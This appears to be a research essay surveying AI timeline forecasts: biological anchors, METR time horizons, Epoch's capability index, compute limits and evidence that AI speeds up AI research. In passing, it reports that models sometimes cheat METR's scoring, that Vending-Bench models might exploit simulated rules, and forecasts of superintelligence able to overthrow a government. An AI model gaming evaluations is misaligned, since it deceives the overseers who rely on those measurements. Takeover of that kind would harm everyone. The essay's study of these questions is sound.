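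This difference becomes large as it compounds. If effective compute starts at GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches about 4 × 10²⁸ by 2030, barely past the lowest of Cotra's anchors. At 10.7-fold it reaches 2 × 10³³, past the genome anchor and about one order of magnitude short of the nine-hour model. When Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the forecast, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

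Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two or three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something nobody has built yet. For leading models, the measured halving time is seven or eight months, so even the study's rate was too slow. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which few simple improvements remained, while developers of leading models still had many to find. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

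The forecast was much less sensitive to the odd-looking analogies that were mocked most. When the 2022 summary changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth and adjusted several other inputs, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified a more serious weakness, which was that the model used a single number for each rate of progress. Using a range of possible rates would have put more probability on early dates.

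The corrected date of 2030 assumes that 10³³ FLOP would be enough, but nobody knows whether it would. By the same arithmetic, training passed the human-lifetime anchor around 2025, and transformative AI did not follow. This is one reason to prefer Karnofsky's reading in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most criticisms of the method but still found it useful for setting limits on the date.

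Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ widely. In one rerun of the analysis in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the computation needed to match an existing level of performance falls by a median factor of 16 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds that changes to the core learning algorithm after the transformer have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or 30% to 40% a year. Both could be right if most of the gains came from elsewhere, such as better training data. Models might then improve quickly at work for which developers can produce good data, and much less at everything else.

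### The abilities that scaling may not supply

Karnofsky thought the most common objection to the forecast was that trial-and-error training might never teach a machine everything a person learns, however large the network. He found this unpersuasive because the people who argued it had been bad at predicting what would be difficult for AI. By 2025, critics were applying the objection to particular abilities.

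Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, focused on continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job while doing it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending more than 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. A human editor might start no better, but would notice mistakes, learn what the audience liked and be excellent after six months. A model can pick up his preferences during a session but loses them when it ends.

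Patel argued that written instructions are a poor substitute for learning on the job. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and handing the next one a page of advice, which would never teach anyone to play. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, companies would automate many tasks but less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

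People also learn from far fewer examples than models do. Patel doubted that AI would soon operate a computer reliably, because developers had no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the internet's text, and a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thought the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. A month earlier, Karpathy had told Patel that useful agents would take about a decade. Willison explains in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy meant an agent one could hire like an employee or an intern, a much higher standard than a program that completes tasks with tools.

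Reinforcement learning makes the shortage of examples a bigger problem, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. Companies have been building practice environments to train models to use a browser or a spreadsheet. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, as humans do, these environments are pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

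The dilemma is not a strict one, because practice in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn, as a reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied. One test is whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster without further training. Patel himself expected imperfect versions of continual learning to come first, and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

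The ability to have original ideas is harder to define. It came up in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion among three researchers. According to a Chinese-language account of the debate, *我们距离RSI还有多远* (Zhang), Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten distinguished research with a measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can specify beforehand. His example of the second kind is the first GPT model. While DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. That choice led to the present generation of AI, though no existing measure of progress had pointed to it. O'Neill worries that developers may need another such idea, and that current models may be unable to help find it.

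Models also cannot simply keep learning, because, according to O'Neill, after hundreds of small updates from examples they start to lose general abilities they had learned earlier. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the network less and so preserves more, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he considers forgetting "totally curable" and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. If he is right, continual learning will require a change of method, but that change may not take long.

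Incremental engineering might also come close to continual learning. The participants in Patel's debate expected companies to retrain and replace their models more and more often, from every three months to every week, every day and eventually every hour. Customers would find it hard to distinguish a model retrained every hour on the previous hour's work from one that learns continually.

### What happened when agents improved

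Agents became much more useful at the end of 2025, but Wiblin found that none of these gaps had visibly closed. Only two months after saying AGI was a decade away, Karpathy complained that he had fallen behind as a programmer, but he was talking about coding and did not give a new date for AGI. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, considered the improvement in agents an inflection point but also documented limitations that persisted.

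This counts against the strongest version of the missing-ability argument, according to which agents could not do long, valuable work until they learned like people. Agents now do such work in programming. But the improvement was greatest on tasks a computer can check, as the argument implied. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecast that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on some software projects that would take a person years, provided the projects were easy to check and required few new ideas. Even after very large gains on checkable work, Redwood put the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from around 15%.

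If AI research is mostly work whose results can be checked, a gap in AI's performance between such work and other work matters less. As in Cotra's 2022 revision, AI that automated this research could then discover continual learning without a human having to invent it first.

Patel has since adopted this position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He had watched models advance in areas with checkable answers and considered what that implied for AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he maintains his earlier criticism that models' missing learning abilities make them less productive, and says that people who think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar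 work are wrong, but he now doubts that these abilities have to come first.

The best objection to this is O'Neill's distinction between improving a training program until a test score rises, which is checkable, and choosing what to train for, which may not be. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, agrees that models still lack judgement, and says each new one impresses people until they have used it for a while. In September 2026 he nevertheless expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all work done on a computer within three to four years.

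Others who once expected a longer wait have also shortened their forecasts. In 2023, Ege Erdil's median date for automating nearly all remote jobs was about 2063. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median for full automation is now 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who introduced prosaic AGI as a possibility worth preparing for, now gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

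These people talk to each other and see the same results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

### Chips, memory and the cost of long reasoning

Even if known methods could produce transformative AI, developers might run out of the means to scale them. In 2025 Patel estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and argued that limits on chips, electricity and money would all prevent this from continuing past the end of the decade.

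Money limits how long the computing used in training can keep growing fourfold a year. If computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, budgets must grow about 2.7-fold a year to keep up that pace. A company that spent $10 billion on a training run in 2026 would need about $500 billion for its successor in 2030 and $3.6 trillion in 2032. Wiblin's limit on chips and memory would apply at about the same time, and AI companies would then have to wait for new factories.

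Progress would slow at that point but wouldn't have to stop. If computing power stayed constant while algorithms still improved threefold a year, a tenfold gain in effective compute would take about 2.1 years instead of one. Developers three such gains short of transformative AI in 2030 would reach it in 2036 instead of 2033. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms and will have used up the easier improvements. Patel therefore expected AGI "this decade or bust", meaning that its probability per year would fall sharply after 2030.

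Cotra's 2022 forecast has a similar shape with later dates. In it, the probability that transformative AI has arrived rises by nearly four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one point a year in the 2040s, because she expected the rapid growth in spending to end. Limits on inputs therefore make intermediate dates less likely. If scaling doesn't produce transformative AI before money and chips run short, it could take a long time to arrive.

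The cost of using models might become a limit sooner. Reasoning models work through long chains of thought, and the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that over seven years models have grown 4,000-fold in size while the number of times they run per task has grown about 100,000-fold. He thinks the cost of the best performance on METR's tasks may well have risen exponentially, despite large gains in efficiency. If cost grew faster than task length, AI would eventually cost more than paying people to do the same work.

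Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A more detailed Redwood analysis estimates the cost of computing as a share of the cost of human labour on the same tasks, using each model's successful attempts at tasks near the longest that the model can complete half the time. The share is about 3% for current leading models and has not increased as models have improved. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months.

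Redwood and Ord disagree partly about method. Ord takes the budget per task at which a model's time horizon stops growing and divides it by that horizon. Redwood objects that this overstates the hourly cost, because the budget must also cover successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. For example, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10. Redwood's criticism seems right for the tasks that models complete. However, a model may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make the 3% figure too low.

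The 3% figure also excludes the cost of checking the AI's work. If a ten-hour task costs $1,000 in wages and an AI attempt costs $30, an employee who needs an hour to check the answer adds $100. In that case, better reliability would save much more than cheaper computing, which could save at most $30 per attempt.

Spending more on computing does not consistently make AI agents more reliable. In *Expenditure on Agents*, written for METR, Cunningham (2026) finds that agents generally either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. There are few tasks that an agent can do only at a higher cost than a person. METR has proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more below that budget, and the person achieves more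 above it.

The ability of the best models limits transformative AI more than their running costs do. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly, partly because developers can train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones. A company that finds an agent too expensive this year may therefore find it affordable later.

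### When doing without a new idea means a longer wait

The assumption of incremental improvement lengthens a forecast if known methods have a limit below what transformative AI requires. A model that could not learn new skills efficiently might have fallen short of Cotra's original bar, but it would meet her later one if it could automate most of AI research. So two people who agree that scaling will never produce a human-like learner can still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.

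A ceiling might not cause a long delay, because researchers would look for a way past it. Yudkowsky argued that AI would arrive well before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would invent a better method first. Readers of Astral Codex Ten have debated the same question about continual learning. One expects companies to make it a priority if scaling stops producing gains, while another replies that they are already working hard on every approach they can think of. If the second reader is right, companies have less spare effort to redirect, and a ceiling would last longer.

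Made-up numbers help to separate these questions. Suppose the chance of transformative AI by 2035 is 80% if present methods are sufficient and 20% if a new idea is needed. Someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely would put the overall chance at 50%. Assuming that nobody finds a new idea lowers this to 40%. A sceptic who gives present methods only a 10% chance of being sufficient would start at 26%, and the same assumption lowers that to 8%.

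## What capability tests show about steady progress and jumps

If present methods can produce transformative AI, when it arrives depends on how quickly they are improving. Two measures go back far enough to show a trend. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. Both show fast and fairly even progress that sped up during 2024. But they mostly cover work that a computer can check, and models do much worse on work that needs judgement.

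### How METR measures time horizons

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a result a computer can score. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

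A task also has to be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system counts as a single task if each repair exposes the next fault, because people can't divide up the work.

METR then runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is

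*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)ᵝ),

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

### The doubling time

The doubling time fell in stages, from about seven months to about four. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) puts it at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

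Greenblatt had thought that progress might be much faster in 2025, with the horizon perhaps reaching eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training models much bigger than GPT-4. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Progress had sped up by around half, but he saw no very large jumps.

METR fitted several curves to the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential, which has a constant doubling time, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite on a specific date. METR has also seen no sign of growth slowing.

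The doubling time seems more trustworthy than the time horizons themselves. METR's original analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few people or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

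That second error, a factor of 2.3, is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent rate. A mistake in the doubling time would matter more. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the trend look slower than it is.

### Why METR ran short of hard tasks

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast that soon looked too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

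She did not take that figure literally. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that would take more than 14 months to cover at four months per doubling. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. To find the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are easier and harder than that point, and it had few harder ones.

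In May 2026, METR added an early estimate of the time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR then built a new set of much longer tasks, introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

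This is close to the earlier trend. A horizon that starts at 12 hours in February and doubles every four months reaches 40 hours in September. So the latest reading shows no sign of a slowdown or a large jump, although METR changed the tasks in between.

The human times in the new set are mostly estimates, and the reliance on estimates will probably grow. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task would take a working year, during which the horizon would double three times at the recent rate. METR can therefore measure how steep the trend is fairly well up to a day or so of work, but beyond that the measurement depends more and more on people's guesses about how long a project would take.

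### The faster slope after reasoning models

Epoch AI designed the ECI to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model by finding the values that best reproduce the published scores. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Among models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose by six points a year. The faster rise has been very steady. Thirteen models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them lie within about 2.2 points of a straight trend line, which is less than two months of progress. The fit is this close partly because Epoch drew the line through these same models.

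Reasoning models brought both a jump in capability scores and faster growth afterward, and the faster growth has mattered more. When the first ones appeared, the new trend line stood about 4.7 points above the old one. By June 2026, the actual trend had reached 162, while the old one would have reached about 144. The initial jump explains only about a quarter of that 18-point difference, and nearly two years of faster growth explain the rest.

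It is less certain that reasoning caused the whole change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the rates at about eight points a year before the change and 15 after it, and dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, but that began only in October 2024. The dates may be imprecise, or developers may have been getting more out of reinforcement learning before they released anything called a reasoning model.

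The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on programming and other checkable problems, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A straight line on the ECI doesn't mean that usefulness grows by equal amounts, since the size of a point depends on Epoch's statistical model. The index can show that one year's gain was unusual compared with another's, but not how many more jobs a model could do.

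### Claude Mythos, a jump of about three months

Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a model from one developer beating that developer's own trend. According to Wiblin, it achieved six months of progress in three, which put it about three months ahead of the trend. Three months of progress is 3.5 points on Epoch's scale, and it would multiply the time horizon by about 1.7 if the horizon doubles every four months.

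A gain of this size is hard to tell from noise. In June 2026, Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting model ran from three points below the trend line to five above, so a model 3.5 points ahead would have fallen within that range. METR could not confirm the jump either, because Mythos Preview was at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

Epoch's data do not include Mythos Preview, but they do cover public models released soon afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new record in June, about half a point above the trend line, or two weeks ahead of it. No model had beaten that record by mid-August, when the trend was two points higher. Whatever happened inside Anthropic, the best publicly available models did not stay above the trend.

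Wiblin's explanation, that Anthropic trained a much larger model, fits this pattern of a single gain followed by progress at the usual rate. GPT-4.5 is a partial parallel. It was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, and it scored about two points above the trend for models without reasoning, equal to four months of progress at that trend's slower rate.

However, the only direct evidence of Mythos's size is a rumour, and Greenblatt observes that several companies trained models far larger than GPT-4 in 2025 without producing a very large jump, which counts somewhat against the explanation. Increasing model size may reliably bring a few months' gain, which observers notice only when a developer does it earlier than usual. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a rival explanation, as it attributes most of a longer-lasting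 acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If model size caused the jump, Anthropic made a one-time gain of about three months, and the long-run trend already includes similar gains from earlier generations. If AI was speeding up the research, progress should stay faster than before, and the return to the old rate after Mythos would be temporary.

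A larger jump may have occurred in a narrower ability, solving problems without writing out intermediate steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of this ability in GPT-6 Astra. Earlier work with the same tasks, using models up to April 2026, predicted that models' time horizon on these tasks would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes, years ahead of the forecast.

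The estimate is rough because Astra can do nearly all of the tasks. But on METR's ordinary test, where models can write out their reasoning, Astra is roughly on the trend. A model can therefore improve sharply in one component ability without a comparable increase in the length of the projects it can complete.

### How often technologies jump

Jumps far above a trend are unusual in the history of technology, but they happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, describes a search for such jumps in 37 technological trends. For each trend, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps.

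The ten include the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. These depended on a new principle or a new kind of system. But the list also includes the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any before it. Its builders mostly used known methods on a much greater scale, as Anthropic seems to have done with Mythos. Nobody launched a larger ship for about 40 years, so the jump did not speed up later progress.

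These counts do not give the probability of a jump in AI. The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look larger in slow fields. A fourfold jump equals a century of progress for a technology that improves by 1.4% a year, but eight months for a time horizon that doubles every four months.

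### What a jump would do to the date

The earlier calculation, in which a 16-hour horizon needed about seven doublings to reach 2,000 hours, can also show how much a jump matters compared with the other assumptions. A sudden fourfold gain, much larger than the one from Mythos, removes two of those doublings. The table also gives results for a threshold ten times higher, or about ten years of one person's work.

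| Path from a 16-hour horizon | Doublings needed | Months at the four-month rate | Months at the seven-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| To 2,000 hours, with a fourfold jump | 5.0 | 20 | 35 |
| To 20,000 hours | 10.3 | 41 | 72 |
| To 20,000 hours, with a fourfold jump | 8.3 | 33 | 58 |

Even with the jump, progress at the seven-month rate reaches the threshold later than progress at the four-month rate does without it. The jump would have to be eightfold to close that gap. Raising the threshold tenfold adds more time than the jump saves. Disagreement about whether there will be a jump therefore affects the forecast less than disagreement about the rate or the threshold.

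A jump matters more if progress is otherwise slow. With a doubling time of three years, a fourfold jump would bring the 2,000-hour horizon six years closer. At recent rates, the same jump would bring it less than a year closer, unless it also sped up later progress, as reasoning models seem to have done.

All of this assumes that the trend continues and that 2,000 hours is a meaningful threshold. The AI Futures Model, which uses these trends to make forecasts, depends on assumptions about both. The results so far are also limited to well-specified tasks, and success on them may not carry over to the rest of a job.

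### Tests of messy work

METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. Employees deal with other people, rely on things they learned months ago and often have no agreed measure of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a computer scored it. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

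A gap of that size would not necessarily add decades. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. If the horizon for some kind of work is a thousand times shorter but also doubles every four months, it is about ten doublings behind, a delay of about three years and four months. The delay would be much longer if AI improves more slowly at messy work.

Companies have begun to publish results from their own employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform on the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a finished model). Performance varies widely even within one company's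 technical work.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that such data discredit forecasts that extend METR's trend. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the lengths of tasks that models complete successfully 80% of the time. According to Faisal, Naam puts this length at about nine minutes for real work at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from METR's test are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

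Naam is right that there is a gap, but its size depends on the method. He estimates METR horizons from ECI scores, and the two measures do not correspond closely for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are five points apart on the ECI, which equals about four months of progress, or one doubling of the time horizon. METR measured their horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes and 12 hours, a difference of more than two doublings.

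The 80% standard also makes agents' performance on real work look especially bad. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If one request in five is unworkable, perhaps because the necessary data don't exist, no model can succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the task. OpenAI's figure of 46% suggests that its agents' horizon at 50% success is roughly two to four hours. A working week is 10 to 20 times longer, which is a large gap but smaller than the one at 80%.

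Part of the remaining gap may arise because METR bases its task times on people who are new to a project. A task that METR counts as eight hours might take one of OpenAI's own researchers two hours.

Naam's most important criticism is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But one of those forecasts is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which progress keeps accelerating, so the gap to it would widen even if performance on real work improved at a constant rate. Four months of data from one company also cannot establish a trend, particularly if employees give harder tasks to better models.

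The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose the horizon on messy work is 33 times shorter than 16 hours, or about 29 minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours would then take 12 doublings instead of seven. Those 12 doublings would take four years at four months each, seven years at seven months each, and 12 years at a year each.

METR's newest tests are meant to measure judgement directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in one task had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

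Models still made some progress at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has only these two grades and few tasks of this kind, which is too little data to calculate a doubling time. The improvement between the two grades could be small or very large.

Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is good evidence of a gap in November-era models, but a pass mark that every model fails cannot show whether the gap is closing, because a near pass and a clear failure count the same.

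Other tests give results that are easier to track over time but leave out some of the messiness of real work. In OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, professionals compare AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which is which. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. That is very fast progress on office work, but each task came with a clear brief and the necessary files, so GDPval does not test whether a model can work out what needs doing.

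In Vending-Bench 2, a test from the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Higher profits would show better long-term planning, but a model might learn to exploit the rules that the simulated suppliers and customers follow.

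Andon Labs and Anthropic also let Claude run a small real shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money in its first month in 2025 and did much better later that year. By then the companies had switched to newer models, provided better business software and added a second AI as Claude's manager, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models. To measure whether AI is catching up on messy work, researchers would have to keep the tasks and tools the same over several generations of models and compare each generation with people doing the same job.

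## Evidence from AI companies on whether AI speeds up AI research

As AI gets better at AI research, it can speed up all later progress. The strong form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A much weaker form would still affect the timing. If AI only doubled the pace of research on existing methods, ten years of incremental progress would take five.

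Benchmarks of finished models can't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points out. The evidence has to come from inside the AI companies, which choose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes these voluntary releases as patchy and the existing data as insufficient for forecasting how the automation of AI research will progress.

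### Code, automation levels and staff surveys

By mid-2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also reported that its engineers each produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of the year as they had earlier. In September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026). None of the work was yet at Level 5, the highest level on Anthropic's scale of automation.

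Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to convert one into the other with a standard economic model in which people can partly substitute code for other work. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and code output rises by a factor *M*, research output rises by

*M*ᵝ.

With *M* = 8, researchers would get about 2.8 times as much done if β = 50%, and 1.9 times as much if β = 30%.

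In this model, Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that researchers divide their time well between coding and other work. He allows some substitution between the two because the code figure would otherwise be impossible. If every result needed as much code as before, and coding had taken half of people's time, even instant coding would only double the time for other work. Researchers would then produce at most twice the results and twice the code. An eightfold rise in code means that they now use far more code per result, or that much of the extra code adds little. One reader suggested that teams may be testing more product ideas without finding good ones more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

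Tasks other than writing code also limit how much AI speeds up research. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and Wiblin notes that coding takes up less of the staff's time as AI takes it over. The remaining work includes choosing goals, and Anthropic says that Claude is still far behind skilled people at this, although it can match or beat them at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

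Companies also ask their employees how much AI helps. After Mythos Preview, a claim circulated that AI had made Anthropic employees four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt interprets this strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He considered it very unlikely that the AI was that useful.

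An earlier survey of Anthropic staff also had problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

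### Trials of programmers with and without AI

METR had reason to distrust such surveys because of a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

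Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%.

The slowdown result is now out of date. It was measured with tools that predate the agents of late 2025, and the programmers already knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. The gap between felt and measured speed is more relevant to the company surveys. The programmers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were working at 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to users of later models.

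METR's second experiment, which began in late 2025, gave less clear results. Programmers who returned from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true speedup was larger. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and some programmers avoided tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR also couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It therefore considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the gain. The same difficulties would affect a trial of today's agents, probably more severely.

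Even a perfect measurement of time saved could mislead, because people choose different work when they have AI. METR's 2026 survey of people who use AI at work distinguishes speed from value for this reason. For example, someone may quickly produce ten extra charts that nobody would have thought worth making before, which greatly increases their speed but barely changes the value of their week's work.

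### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

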